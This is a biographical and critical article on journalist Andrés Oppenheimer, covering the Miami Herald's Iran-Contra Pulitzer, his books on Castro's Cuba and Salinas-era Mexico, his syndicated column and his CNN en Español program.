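# Andrés Oppenheimer: a career in newspapers, television and books

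## From Buenos Aires to a shared Pulitzer Prize, 1976–1987

Andrés Oppenheimer is an Argentine-born journalist who built his career in the United States, mostly at the Miami Herald, a Florida daily long known for its Latin American coverage. Spanish-language readers know him largely through his syndicated column on international affairs, The Oppenheimer Report. By 2022 it was running twice a week in more than 60 newspapers, including La Nación in Argentina, Reforma in Mexico, El Mercurio in Chile and El Comercio in Peru. That count comes from Concordia's *Andres Oppenheimer* (2022), a promotional biography from a group that organizes policy conferences. He also reaches Spanish speakers through his books and Oppenheimer Presenta, the interview program he began on CNN en Español in 2012.

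### Education and first jobs

Oppenheimer studied law at the University of Buenos Aires before becoming a journalist, though the biographies that mention these studies don't mention a law degree. In 1976 he moved to the United States on a fellowship from the World Press Institute, which takes foreign journalists around the country. In an interview for the institute around 2018, he remembered liking the diversity of opinion among the people he met and called the fellowship "a quick course of all the things that this country represents."

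Oppenheimer left Argentina in 1976, the year Lieutenant General Jorge Rafael Videla overthrew President Isabel Perón in a military coup. The country had been in turmoil since before the death in 1974 of her husband and predecessor, Juan Domingo Perón. The junta's campaign against its opponents became known as the Dirty War. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Jacobo Timerman, who had founded the newspaper La Opinión in 1971, printed the names of the *desaparecidos*, the people the regime had made disappear. Censorship ended the analytical, politically engaged journalism that La Opinión had helped establish. Some journalists kept denouncing the state's violence, either from exile or from isolation at home.

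It is unclear how far any of this drove Oppenheimer to leave Argentina. A La Nación reporter who interviewed him wrote that he left to take up the fellowship, was unable to return during the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, and so decided to stay and work in America. The reporter's paraphrase gives no reason why he could not return, but it suggests that he went abroad as a visitor and only later became an emigrant. Neither the interview nor the Concordia biography gives the month he left, so he may have gone before or after the coup in March.

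He spent a year at Macalester College in St. Paul, Minnesota, and then took a master's degree in journalism at Columbia University in New York in 1978. Columbia Journalism School's *1986*, a page about the Iran-Contra coverage, lists him with that year's class.

After that he worked for five years at the Associated Press, the American news agency, in New York. Neither Concordia nor *Andres Oppenheimer*, from his publisher Penguin Random House, gives the year he joined the Herald. Counting five years from a 1978 degree gives about 1983, assuming he went straight from Columbia to the agency and then straight to Miami. Concordia lists his earlier Herald jobs as Mexico City bureau chief, foreign correspondent and business writer. The list seems to be in reverse chronological order, so he probably started on business news.

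### The Iran-Contra affair

The scandal that brought the Herald its prize joined two secret operations of President Ronald Reagan's administration. In Nicaragua, rebels known as the Contras were fighting the left-wing Sandinista government. The CIA had organized them in 1981 with officers from Argentina's military, which was still running the dictatorship that had kept Oppenheimer abroad. Congress restricted American support for the rebels through a series of spending-bill amendments, the Boland amendments, which the encyclopedia entry *Iran-Contra Affair* dates to 1982 through 1986. The White House turned to private citizens, foreign donors and arms dealers to get around the restrictions. Meanwhile, the administration was selling weapons to Iran, which it publicly denounced as a supporter of terrorism, in the hope that Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. Lieutenant Colonel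 Oliver North, a Marine on the staff of the National Security Council, worked on both operations, and part of the profit from the Iranian sales went to the Contras. Reagan accepted responsibility for the arms-for-hostages deal but denied knowing about the diversion.

### What the Herald reported

The Herald was reporting on the Nicaraguan side of the affair well over a year before the scandal had a name. Alfonso Chardy, a Mexican-born correspondent in Washington who had also worked for the Associated Press, was its main reporter on the story. His widow, the journalist Siobhan Morrissey, said in his Miami Herald obituary, *Alfonso Chardy, revered Herald reporter who broke news from D.C.* (2024), that in June 1985 he became the first reporter to connect North with the private aid reaching the Contras. She said two sources confirmed to him over breakfast one Saturday that Vice President George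 Bush's office had been coordinating the resupply effort with North. She also said North tried to stop publication and threatened to bar Chardy permanently from the Contras' bases.

Robert Parry made a rival claim, writing on Consortium News that in June 1985, while at the Associated Press, he produced the first story to mention North's secret supply operation. Both his claim and the one for the Herald, which came from a reporter's widow, were made long after the events, and both point to the same month. Without comparing the two articles, there is no good way to tell which came first. It is easier to show that the Herald kept covering the story.

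On December 2, 1985, the Contras shot down a Soviet-supplied Nicaraguan helicopter with a SAM-7, a Soviet-made shoulder-fired missile, reportedly killing 12 Nicaraguan soldiers and two Cuban pilots. The Sandinistas accused the United States of providing the missile, which Secretary of State George Shultz denied. *U.S. helped contras get missiles*, published in the Miami Herald on January 18, 1986, cited sources in the administration and Congress who agreed that the United States had not supplied the weapon. But it reported that officials who monitored the rebels had told them, through third parties, how to buy such missiles from foreign dealers. Other officials in Central America, acting on their own, had described the weak points of the Russian helicopters, and North had suggested to private fund-raisers that they might steer the rebels toward a seller.

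Many of the article's sources were anonymous, but John Singlaub, a retired Army general and the Contras' chief private fund-raiser, spoke on the record. He acknowledged that he had been "instrumental" in getting the missiles, which he said cost about $45,000 each. He said he had discussed the plans with North to keep officials informed, but denied that North or anyone else in government had guided him. The first four missiles reached the Contras' camps in Honduras in April 1985, and at least three would not fire because moisture had damaged the triggers. The article's sources thought the officials involved had hidden their involvement so well that nobody was likely to prove they had broken the congressional ban.

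The Miami Herald's *Despite ban, U.S. helping contras*, published on June 8, 1986, reported that North oversaw a network of private operatives who helped the rebels find weapons and plan strategy, and that CIA officers advised him. Singlaub served as military adviser and arms broker. Robert Owen, a 32-year-old who had been a paid State Department consultant until eleven days earlier, carried messages, advice and funds. Both men reported to North, often in his office next to the White House. The article also reported that the CIA had secretly passed between $1.5 million and $3 million to the Contras' umbrella organization since the previous year.

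Two administration officials and a rebel leader, all unnamed, provided the evidence for the network. They also said the administration believed it was honoring the law as long as private citizens did the work. An administration official insisted that North had done nothing illegal, and the CIA maintained that it had complied with Congress. Still, most of the Contra half of the affair, including North's central role, was in print in the month when Congress was due to vote on another $100 million for the rebels.

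The account the Herald's sources gave in June became much harder to deny on October 5, 1986, when a young Sandinista soldier shot down a C-123K cargo plane near the Costa Rican border, killing three of the four crew members. Sandinista forces captured the fourth, an American named Eugene Hasenfus. The Tico Times' *Iran-Contra Unraveled* (2014) traces the exposure of the affair to his capture. The soldier used a SAM-7, and in January the Herald had traced the contras' purchase of the same type of missile.

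The Miami Herald followed with stories on related parts of the operation. According to a chronology in the Central American magazine Envío, the Herald revealed on October 13 that the administration had been passing secret information to journalists for three years to wear down international support for the Sandinistas. On November 2 the paper published *How jail escapee joined rebels' supply network* (1986), about Luis Posada, a Cuban exile and former CIA instructor who had turned up in the supply operation at Ilopango, in El Salvador. A law enforcement official in Washington told the paper that Posada could not have got in there without some CIA involvement.

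Others broke the Iranian half of the story. Al-Shiraa, a Lebanese magazine, revealed the arms sales in early November, and the administration disclosed the diversion of profits later that month. The same day, Reagan fired North and accepted the resignation of John Poindexter, the national security adviser. (*Iran-Contra Affair* places the downing of the plane after the Al-Shiraa report, but the plane came down about a month before it.) Coverage then became widespread. On December 22 Time magazine ran a chronology of both operations, *The Iranscam Trail* (1986), as part of its cover story. In February the Los Angeles Times (1987) described new evidence suggesting that White House aides had encouraged foreign donations to the Contras, and contrasted it with a flat assurance to Congress in 1985 that nobody had solicited any.

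The Miami Herald's *Israeli wheeler-dealers also eyed strategy*, published on December 7, profiled four Israelis who had connected Washington with Tehran: the diplomat David Kimche, the arms dealers Al Schwimmer and Yaacov Nimrodi, and Amiram Nir, a counterterrorism adviser who became North's contact. It traced the payments for the first agreed shipment, in September 1985. Israel sent 500 American-made anti-tank missiles, Iran paid Nimrodi $5 million, and Nimrodi passed $3.5 million to the Israeli government and kept the rest for expenses. An American hostage, Benjamin Weir, was freed the same month. The article relied on earlier news reports and published Israeli accounts, and left several questions open, such as who had tried to send Iran older anti-aircraft missiles than it had asked for. It is a useful synthesis, but unlike the January and June stories, it didn't break news that officials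 wanted to keep quiet.

### The prize and Oppenheimer's part in it

In 1987 the Herald won the Pulitzer Prize for National Reporting, which came with $1,000. The Pulitzer Prizes credit the work to "Miami Herald, by Staff" and honor it for "exclusive reporting and persistent coverage of the U.S. -- Iran-Contra connection." The only finalist was Bob Woodward, for articles exposing covert operations by the Reagan administration.

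Oppenheimer's prize was shared in two ways. Two newspapers won the 1987 Pulitzer Prize for National Reporting, and the Herald's award went to its staff as a whole. *1987 Pulitzer Prizes*, the Pulitzer Prizes' full list for the year, has the other award going to the staff of The New York Times for coverage of the aftermath of the Challenger space shuttle explosion. The Pulitzer board could have named reporters in the Herald's citation, as it did in the one for that year's Public Service prize, which went to The Pittsburgh Press and credits Andrew Schneider and Matthew Brelis. The Herald's citation has no names, and the list of prizes on the Miami Herald website also has "staff" for 1987.

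Biographers have described the prize less precisely. In its English text, Penguin Random House calls Oppenheimer a "co-winner" of the prize as a member of the Herald team that "uncovered the Iran-Contra scandal." In the Spanish text on the same page, it calls him *el ganador*, the winner, though it also mentions the team. "Uncovered" is stronger than the citation's wording, and the Iranian arms sales and the diversion both came out elsewhere. The board praised exclusive reporting and persistence, which fits the record of 1985 and 1986 better.

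There is little record of what Oppenheimer himself did. Columbia Journalism School credits "Andres Oppenheimer and colleagues" with the prize-winning work and directs readers to the missile story of January 18, 1986. This is the closest link between him and a particular article, but it is weak evidence because the school has an interest in crediting its own graduate. The Herald's website carries the January, June and December stories without bylines. The January story also relies heavily on officials and congressional sources in Washington, which was Chardy's beat, though a second reporter could still have contributed.

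The Miami Herald's own obituary of Chardy supports this. It credits him with most of the Iran-Contra stories that earned the prize and does not mention Oppenheimer. But his widow recalled that he always called the work "a team effort," so others could have contributed, and an obituary of one reporter would not necessarily list his colleagues. The bylines in the printed paper would show which stories Oppenheimer wrote or shared. Without them, he can safely be described only as a "member of the winning staff," and even that rests on his old school and his biographers, not on the Pulitzer board.

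## Reporting on Cuba, Mexico and corruption, 1988–2001

Oppenheimer spent most of the decade after the Pulitzer reporting from Latin America, and his first books came out of that work. His biographers say he ran Herald bureaus in Mexico, Colombia and Central America, but they give no years, so the best evidence is how others described him at the time. In August 1992 Fresh Air's *The Future of Cuba after the Soviet Collapse* (1992), a public radio interview, described him as the paper's senior foreign correspondent. By 1997 he was its senior Latin American correspondent. Publishers Weekly's *Bordering on Chaos* says he traveled around Mexico between 1992 and 1995. He may have been Mexico City bureau chief in those years, though a correspondent based in Miami could have made the same trips.

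### Castro's Final Hour

Oppenheimer's first book, *Castro's Final Hour: The Secret Story Behind the Coming Downfall of Communist Cuba*, came out in July 1992, seven months after the Soviet Union, Cuba's main backer, dissolved. A Buenos Aires publisher brought out a Spanish translation, *La hora final de Castro*, the same year.

Oppenheimer made five trips to Cuba in two years and spent more than five months there, according to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *Castro's Final Hour*. Time wrote in its review that most foreign journalists in Havana saw the officials, slipped away to meet a few dissidents and interviewed cab drivers. Oppenheimer carried letters from Cubans in Miami to their relatives on the island, who then trusted him enough to talk. He interviewed about 500 people, including Castro's disaffected daughter Alina, and somehow obtained secret Communist Party documents.

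The letters were a clever way to reach people, but they probably skewed his sample, since Cubans with family in Miami were more likely than most to be fed up with Castro. Oppenheimer asked a Havana pollster for survey results, which showed that in 1989 some 89 percent of respondents had named Castro as the most important political figure in the world, and 95 percent had wanted to keep solving Cuba's problems through a one-party system. He dismissed the polls as biased. Metta Spencer, who reviewed the book for Peace Magazine (*Castro's Final Hour*, 1997), was less sure, and thought nobody could know what Cubans wanted until they had a free election.

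The book opens with the 1989 execution of four Cuban officials by firing squad. The best known was General Arnaldo Ochoa, a decorated commander of the Cuban forces in Angola and a friend of Castro's. A court had convicted the four of smuggling cocaine. They said Castro had tacitly allowed it, but Spencer noted that nobody has proved this. Colonel Tony de la Guardia, who was also executed, came from the upper middle class and had studied in the United States. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of *Castro's Final Hour*, Oppenheimer explained the executions by saying that both men had grown critical of communism and had a feel for business, and that Castro feared a revolt even from officers this close to him. In Havana, people started writing "8A" on walls, a pun on Ochoa's name (*ocho* is Spanish for eight).

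Oppenheimer also reported on Cuba's dealings with Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama. Castro refused Noriega surface-to-air missiles but gave him 80,000 conventional weapons and rockets, and trained Panamanian officers in sabotage. Oppenheimer wrote that Cuba was about to start running Panama's intelligence service when the United States invaded in December 1989. His most striking claim about the Cuban leadership was that reformers at the Communist Party congress of October 1991 came close to approving a plan to move Castro to prime minister and phase out socialism.

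Oppenheimer had reason to expect the government to fall. Cuba had depended on the Soviet bloc for 87 percent of its trade and 90 percent of its oil. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government told Cuba to negotiate with Soviet firms one by one, oil supplies immediately fell by a quarter, and Castro told Cubans to ride bicycles and plow with oxen. The executions had shaken public faith in him, some of his senior officials wanted to take away part of his power, and thousands of Cubans were putting to sea on inner tubes. Communist governments in Europe had just collapsed under what looked like lighter pressure.

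Cuba's government did not fall. In 1997 Spencer wrote that Oppenheimer's prediction had not come true and that the economy had recovered considerably, which made a revolt less likely. Castro gave up power in 2006 because of illness, and his brother Raúl and then Miguel Díaz-Canel carried on the system. A commentator for OnCuba News pointed out that Castro died in 2016, almost a quarter of a century after Oppenheimer's bestseller came out.

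Some reviewers had doubted the forecast from the start, citing Oppenheimer's own reporting. Time's reviewer called the book "solid and engrossing" but found the argument for a "final hour" unconvincing, and thought the book instead showed how Castro stayed in power, through "a combination of personality, national pride and paralyzing fear." Oppenheimer attributed the lack of an uprising to fear of the security apparatus. He also found that Black Cubans, who faced widespread discrimination, still backed Castro because they didn't want the white exiles of Miami to return. These were good reasons to expect the government to survive despite the country's misery. Oppenheimer seems to have wrongly assumed that hardship was enough to bring down a government that still had its police and faced no organized rival.

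Reviewers otherwise liked the reporting. Kirkus Reviews placed the book "well above standard left-bashing" but wanted much more on how American trade policy, the CIA and past US support for the dictator Fulgencio Batista had contributed to Cuba's troubles. The political scientist Laurence Whitehead, in *Cuba Down at Heel* (1995), called it "generally well-documented," though he thought Oppenheimer undercut his own references to Castro's "chronic megalomania."

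Oppenheimer doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the forecast failed. A later edition had a safer subtitle, *An Eyewitness Account of the Disintegration of Castro's Cuba*, which describes a decline without predicting a downfall. When Castro died in 2016, Oppenheimer argued in a column, *Fidel Castro fue todo menos un valiente*, that Castro had been a coward because in 57 years he never risked a free election or allowed an independent newspaper. That is partly an account of how the government lasted, but Oppenheimer presented it as a judgment of Castro's character.

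### Bordering on Chaos

Oppenheimer's book on Mexico was better timed. *Bordering on Chaos*, published in April 1996, covers the two years in which the country went from being a favorite of Wall Street investors to needing emergency loans. The Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI, had governed Mexico since 1929. President Carlos Salinas, in office from 1988 to 1994, had sold off hundreds of state companies and negotiated the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with the United States and Canada.

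On January 1, 1994, the day NAFTA took effect, Indigenous rebels called Zapatistas seized towns in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state. Oppenheimer went into guerrilla territory to interview their masked spokesman, Subcommander Marcos, whom the government later identified as Rafael Guillén, a middle-class former student radical. He described the Zapatistas as "white dominated Marxist guerrillas" and considered Marcos good at publicity but immodest. The book also describes government spending in Chiapas, including an $11 million opera house in San Cristóbal de las Casas, whose designers ordered full air conditioning even though the town is cool all year.

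Gunmen killed the PRI's presidential candidate, Luis Donaldo Colosio, that March and its secretary general, José Francisco Ruiz Massieu, in September. Ruiz Massieu was a former brother-in-law of the president. Oppenheimer saw the killings as part of a fight inside the ruling elite. In a 1997 interview for Frontline's documentary on Mexico, he compared the country to "Chicago 1930" rather than to the Mexico of the 1910 revolution, because clans within the party were fighting over shrinking power. He considered this a symptom of healthy change.

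He was less consistent about who ordered the murders. Victor Perera, a journalism teacher at Berkeley who reviewed the book in *Mexico as Metaphor*, reported that Oppenheimer speculated about a plot by Salinas to create instability and stay in office. But when Frontline asked in 1997 whether he believed the president's brother, Raúl Salinas, was behind the Ruiz Massieu murder, he answered "No." He said the official story had changed five times while he was following it. A Mexican court convicted Raúl Salinas in 1999, but Oppenheimer's caution proved justified when an appeals court cleared him in 2005.

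The Mexican government devalued the peso in December 1994, and within two weeks, by Oppenheimer's account, the currency had lost at least half its value. The economy shrank by about 7 percent in 1995, more than a million people lost their jobs, and the United States provided $20 billion in loans. Oppenheimer blamed the political system. He argued that Salinas had opened the economy but left one-party rule in place, expecting to reform it later. Congress had no independent auditors to check the government's figures, and the central bank did what the president wanted, so investors couldn't tell how bad things were. Oppenheimer later used the same argument, that markets need working institutions, in his case against populism.

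### The dinner in Polanco

The book's best-known episode shows how the party and big business worked together. Oppenheimer reconstructed it in a chapter that Frontline republished as *The Banquet* (1996).

On February 23, 1993, thirty of the richest men in Mexico came to dinner at the home of Antonio Ortiz Mena, a former finance minister, in the Polanco district of Mexico City. President Salinas joined them at nine. The PRI needed a new source of money because the finance secretary, Pedro Aspe, had warned the party president, Genaro Borrego, that the central government would stop funding it. The party had been receiving an estimated $1 billion a year from the government, mostly disguised in the budget as public works, and a party official told Oppenheimer that "the national lottery is the party's petty cash." Borrego also hoped that a party with its own funds would look more democratic.

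Borrego had planned the evening with the banker Roberto Hernández and the construction magnate Gilberto Borja, and the three had agreed on a figure beforehand. After dessert, Hernández said he would do his best to collect $25 million, though someone had to ask whether he meant pesos or dollars.

Some of the guests balked. Ángel Losada, who owned department stores, said he couldn't raise that much and wondered what his American partners would think. Carlos Slim, who had bought the national telephone company, Telmex, agreed to the idea but wished the party had collected the money privately, because a dinner could cause a scandal. Then Emilio Azcárraga, who owned the television network Televisa, stood up and said they had all "earned so much money over the past six years" that they owed the government a debt of gratitude. He offered to more than double his share. By midnight the guests had pledged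 an average of about $25 million each, or $750 million in total. That was more than five times what the Democratic Party had spent on the 1992 US presidential election, though it would have replaced only about nine months of the government's payments to the PRI.

Oppenheimer argued that these men had paid high prices for state companies and received favorable regulation in return. He rejected the suspicion that Salinas had sold them the companies cheaply and was now collecting on the favor. The state banks sold for three times their book value and often more, but a buyer could overpay and still do very well as long as he stayed on good terms with the government. In 1991, shortly after Slim bought Telmex, the government let the company raise telephone rates by 247.4 percent, in a year when it allowed wages to rise by 18 percent. After protests, Telmex settled for 170 percent. NAFTA then shielded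 the new owners from foreign competitors, for ten years in Slim's case, twelve in Azcárraga's and fifteen in Hernández's.

This is a strong argument because it explains both the high prices and the gratitude. The evidence for the deal itself is weaker. Oppenheimer told Frontline that most of the privatizations showed no flagrant abuses and that any "hanky-panky" took place behind the scenes. He thought Salinas had acted mostly for the right reasons, since Mexico had a $98 billion foreign debt to pay.

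Oppenheimer's account of the dinner relies on two or three guests who talked to him, so its dialogue is their recollection. The press had reported details of the meeting within months, but the book described what happened in the room. It is unclear how much money changed hands. Officially the party dropped the plan, but insiders told Oppenheimer that most of the guests paid quietly afterward. Juan Sánchez-Navarro, a businessman who was not invited, told Frontline that he would have declined, partly because he considered the system corrupt.

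By then Borja was raising money for Ernesto Zedillo, who had replaced Colosio as the PRI's candidate and later became president. Borja was also running a construction company that depended largely on government contracts. In May 1994 Oppenheimer asked him whether doing both was a conflict of interest. Borja looked baffled and said that he was helping Zedillo as Gilberto Borja, not as the head of his company.

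### How the Mexico book held up

Reviewers mostly admired the book. Kirkus Reviews called it a "fine journalistic account" and stressed its charge that Wall Street bankers had profited from Mexico's misery. *Shady Business in a Sunny Country* (1996), in the Los Angeles Times, praised its scoops and its sense of the differences between Mexico's regions, but found Oppenheimer too eager to diminish Marcos. The reviewer's only serious objection was that the book leaves out José María Córdoba, whom many considered the second most powerful man in Salinas's government. Oppenheimer emphasized telephone calls between Raúl Salinas and a congressman suspected in the Ruiz Massieu killing, and the reviewer said that the same calls had also gone to Córdoba. That is a damaging omission in a book about hidden power. Perera found Oppenheimer's constant astonishment hard to take from such an experienced reporter.

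Promotional copy has made this reception look better than it was. The *Andres Oppenheimer Profile*, from a speakers' bureau, quotes the Los Angeles Times review as concluding "Not only a must read, a great read." A reposted copy of the review ends with only "a great read," just after a complaint about purple and hyperbolic prose. The profile also cites Frontline's attention to the book as an honor, but Oppenheimer was a consultant to that program, according to Frontline's script, which also called the book a bestseller in Mexico.

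Penguin Random House has since reissued the book in Spanish with a new prologue on presidents Andrés Manuel López Obrador and Claudia Sheinbaum. The publisher suggests that Oppenheimer was perhaps the only journalist of the time to see that the PRI's habits would survive and return, and says that he got everything right (*En todo acertó*). But some of his predictions were wrong. In the Frontline interview, which aired in April 1997, he expected the conservative National Action Party to win Mexico City that year and thought that the PRI would not give up control of Congress. In July the left-wing candidate Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas won the capital, and the PRI lost its majority in the lower house. Three years later it lost the presidency. Oppenheimer had been too quick to expect the Cuban government to fall, and he slightly overestimated the PRI's ability to hold on to power. Still, his explanation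 of why Mexico crashed has held up much better than his forecast for Castro.

### Ojos vendados and the Citibank case

*Crónicas de héroes y bandidos*, published in Mexico by Grijalbo in 1998, collects two decades of Oppenheimer's reports from around Latin America. His next investigation was *Ojos vendados: Estados Unidos y el negocio de la corrupción en América Latina* (2001), whose main title means "blindfolded." In it he shifted his focus from the Latin Americans who took corrupt money to the American companies involved in the region's scandals. The book topped Argentina's bestseller list in May 2001, according to the *Andres Oppenheimer Profile*, which quotes praise at length for the Cuba and Mexico books but none for this one.

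Oppenheimer had already made this kind of charge against an American bank in 1997, when he talked to Frontline about Citibank and Raúl Salinas. Mexican police had arrested Salinas in February 1995, and investigators later found large sums in his name abroad. Oppenheimer listed $100 million in Switzerland, $23 million in London, perhaps $30 million in France and $5 million in Canada, a total of about $158 million before any American accounts. The Los Angeles Times reviewer put the total at $300 million and noted that Salinas had never earned more than $190,000 a year as an official.

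Much of the money came from businessmen. Carlos Peralta transferred about $50 million in four installments, mainly through Citibank in New York. He told Oppenheimer that the money was for an investment fund Salinas was setting up, not a bribe, and that the two had a gentleman's agreement with no receipt. Oppenheimer wondered why a successful businessman would give his money to someone with no experience managing money.

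Investigators told Oppenheimer that a woman they later identified as Salinas's wife took checks to a brokerage house in Mexico City, which sent the money to New York. From there it went to accounts in Switzerland, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Salinas told Citibank that he feared kidnappers and future governments, and the bank set up trusts that hid his name under several layers of secrecy.

The dispute is over what Citibank should have known. A vice president there said she hadn't needed to check where the money came from, because it was like money from the Rockefellers. Oppenheimer didn't believe anyone in Mexico City could have been so innocent. The Mexican press had linked Salinas in June 1991 to a shady deal at the city's racetrack, more stories followed in 1992, and businesspeople called him "Mr. Ten Percent." Oppenheimer accepted that wealthy businessmen everywhere hide money abroad,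 but said banks had their own guidelines against taking large sums from politicians' families. He makes a good case that Citibank ignored warnings, but his evidence doesn't prove that the bank knew the money was corrupt. He accused the US government of the same "see no evil, hear no evil" attitude toward Mexico.

### Awards, 1989–1998

Oppenheimer won five journalism awards in these years, according to Penguin Random House. The Inter American Press Association honored him in 1989 and 1994, and the National Association of Hispanic Journalists did so in 1997. The Spanish daily El País gave him its Ortega y Gasset Award in 1993, the year after his Cuba book. In 1998 he received Columbia University's Maria Moors Cabot Award for reporting on the Americas.

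Neither his publisher nor his speakers' bureau names the winning articles or gives the juries' reasons. Only the dates link the 1993 award to *Castro's Final Hour* and the last two to *Bordering on Chaos*, and he was also writing for the Herald throughout. Columbia, one of the four organizations that gave the awards, was his old school. Even so, the five awards are better evidence of his standing among journalists than his share of a staff Pulitzer, because they went to him by name.

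## Columnist, television host and critic of populism, to 2013

After *Ojos vendados*, Oppenheimer's main work shifted from investigation to commentary. He kept traveling and interviewing presidents, but he now used the material in a syndicated column, a weekly television program and two books about why other countries were overtaking Latin America.

### The Oppenheimer Report

It is unclear when the column began. Vanegas Carvajal, in *Las historias de Oppenheimer. A propósito de “¡Basta de historias”!*, a 2012 Colombian review, describes him as the Herald's Latin America columnist from 1983. That date is almost certainly too early, because he joined the paper around then, probably to write business news. The Argentine historian Federico Poliszuk (2016), in *El populismo en la prensa latinoamericana*, drew on columns going back to 2003 and noted that their criticism of populism had started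 long before then.

Publicity for Oppenheimer's syndicated column differs on how many newspapers carried it. HispanicAd's *Andres Oppenheimer @ Mega TV* (2006), a television station's announcement, put the number at more than 45 besides the Herald. The author note in LAKIS's *Saving the Americas*, a library record of his 2007 book, gives "more than 40." *CNN en Espanol adds Oppenheimer Presenta to Sunday programming* (del Valle, 2012) gives 60, an interview from about mid-2014 on the Peruvian website Lampadia gives more than 50, and Concordia's 2022 biography gives more than 60.

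Poliszuk's list is shorter but easier to check. He named 33 newspapers in 16 countries that had reprinted the column, including La Nación, Reforma, O Estado de S. Paulo in Brazil and El País in Spain. One of them had stopped by the time he wrote, and he left news websites for another study.

The Herald ran the column twice a week by 2006, though del Valle calls it weekly. Many papers may have taken only one of the two columns, which would fit Poliszuk's sample of 300 columns from 2010 to 2015, or about one a week.

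Poliszuk also traced how a single column spread. In April 2012 Argentina's government expropriated a controlling stake in the oil company YPF, and Oppenheimer asked in a headline whether the country was going the wrong way (*¿a contramano del mundo?*). The Herald published the column on April 19, and by April 24 it had appeared in 14 other papers in at least nine countries (Poliszuk's count of 15 includes the Herald). The next year, a column on the reelection of Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, spread just as widely.

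In *Menos confianza en la democracia* ("Less Confidence in Democracy"), a column that La Nación printed in 2017, Oppenheimer used what seems to have been his standard method. He started with the news that Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Brazil would all elect presidents within 12 months. Then he cited a survey that Vanderbilt University had presented in Miami that week. According to the survey, support for democracy in the region had fallen from 66.4 percent to 57.8 percent in two years, and almost 38 percent of Latin Americans said they would back a coup if it helped against crime and corruption.

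He then went through the candidates he considered populists: Andrés Manuel López Obrador in Mexico and Gustavo Petro in Colombia on the left, and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil on the right. He quoted one expert, Frank Mora of Florida International University, who warned that populists could exploit the disenchantment and destroy democratic institutions. Oppenheimer ended with his own opinion that it was too early to say whether all this would happen, but he predicted that the region was running out of time to put joint pressure on Venezuela.

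The survey figures make Oppenheimer's argument look firmer than it is. The survey found that people were unhappy with democracy, but it did not show that those people were turning to López Obrador, Bolsonaro and Petro. Oppenheimer inferred that himself. López Obrador and Bolsonaro won in 2018, and Petro lost.

### Oppenheimer Presenta

Oppenheimer's television program was almost a decade old when CNN en Español picked it up. Newlink, a Miami communications company, launched it as a one-hour weekly show, according to Next TV's *Newlink Launches Latin American News Show*. The undated notice is probably from 2003, because the first guests included Elisa Carrió, described as a recent Argentine presidential candidate, and Jorge Castañeda, a former Mexican foreign minister. They debated President George W. Bush's Latin American policy with Otto Reich, his special envoy to the region. Stations in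 16 countries carried the show, including Televisa's in Mexico.

At first the program had no outlet in the mainland United States. Mega TV, a South Florida station, added it on Sunday nights at the end of 2006. At some point it also ran on V-me, an American Spanish-language network, and in 19 other countries, according to Google Play's short author biography, *Andrés Oppenheimer*. At the launch, Newlink promised that the program would reach more than 57 million households. Mega TV repeated the same number in its announcement three years later, when the list of stations had changed. The figure counts homes that could receive the channels, not people who watched the program.

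CNN en Español showed the first edition of *Oppenheimer presenta* on Sunday, April 1, 2012, at 9 p.m. *CNN en Español to air weekly program Oppenheimer presenta* (2012), in the trade publication PRODU, confirms the date. The subject was drug legalization, and the main guest was Colombia's president, Juan Manuel Santos, who was about to host a summit of the hemisphere's leaders in Cartagena. Oppenheimer had been a political analyst on the channel since at least 2006. The channel had 7 million subscribing homes in the United States, according to del Valle, and as many as 27 million in Latin America, counting hotel rooms. That was fewer than Newlink's 57 million, but he now had one channel and one time slot across the region instead of various local stations.

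The program, which airs on CNN on Sundays, resembles his column in La Nación. According to CNN's description, reproduced by the podcast directory Pod Engine, each week's program covers one topic and has a star guest, whose position four or five other guests then discuss. Oppenheimer gives his opinion at the end, and it often matches what he has written in the newspaper that week.

He won three more awards in these years. Del Valle and HispanicAd date his King of Spain prize, which the Spanish news agency EFE awards with the king, to 2001. Vanegas Carvajal gives 2001 in one place and 2002 in another, and says the prize was for *Ojos vendados*. He also lists an Overseas Press Club award and a Suncoast Emmy, without dates. Mega TV was advertising the program as an Emmy winner in December 2006, so that prize came earlier. The station's announcement didn't mention that the Suncoast Emmy is a regional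 award for television in Florida and nearby areas.

### Cuentos chinos

Oppenheimer's *Cuentos chinos* (2005) takes its title from a Spanish phrase for tall stories, literally "Chinese tales". The book is about the tall stories that he thought Latin Americans were hearing from their own leaders and from Washington while China grew rich. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, he contrasted bleak forecasts for the region, from a US intelligence think tank and a German member of the European Parliament, with the cheerful speeches of presidents such as Venezuela's Hugo Chávez, Mexico's Vicente Fox and Argentina's Néstor Kirchner.

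He explained the book in an interview with the Mexican magazine Letras Libres (2006). His central claim was that a country's development no longer depended much on whether its government was left or right, but on whether it attracted capital or scared it away. Communist China, capitalist Ireland, and Chile and Spain under socialist governments were all attracting capital and reducing poverty. He used poverty as the measure of success because critics distrusted growth figures. He also counted domestic capital, and said Mexico would be a different country if Mexicans brought home even 20 percent of the money they kept abroad. He thought the state still had to keep people safe in the street and protect their investments from the next president's whims.

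On the way to Beijing, Oppenheimer read that Chávez had closed the McDonald's restaurants in Venezuela. When he arrived, he found the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper celebrating the company's plan to expand from 600 restaurants in China to 1,000 within a year. (McDonald's was also one of the first companies to take an interest in advertising on his television program.) When he asked an economic official whether China really meant to privatize 100,000 companies in five years, the official angrily called the figure a lie and said the true number was much higher.

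A Chinese scholar of Latin America, sitting beside a red flag, told Oppenheimer that the party had decided about twenty years earlier that China's future depended on China alone. The scholar was surprised that Latin Americans still discussed dependency theory, which blames rich countries, above all the United States, for the region's poverty. Hernandez Alende picked out this scene in a short review, *For Richer, for poorer*. China is an awkward example to use in favor of open markets, because its government kept control of the banks and the largest companies, managed the currency and made many foreign firms take local partners. When Oppenheimer said he wasn't proposing China as a model, he meant its dictatorship, not its economic policy.

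That left Ireland as his favorite democratic example. He called the Irish the Latin Americans of Europe, with the same reputation for being late, bohemian and good at music, and said they had gone from among the poorest people in the European Union to among the richest in 12 years. He cited them to counter the idea that some cultures cannot develop. Two years after the interview, Ireland's property boom collapsed, and in 2010 the country needed an €85 billion rescue. It later recovered, so his point about culture still holds, but Ireland in 2006 was a poor example of sound policy.

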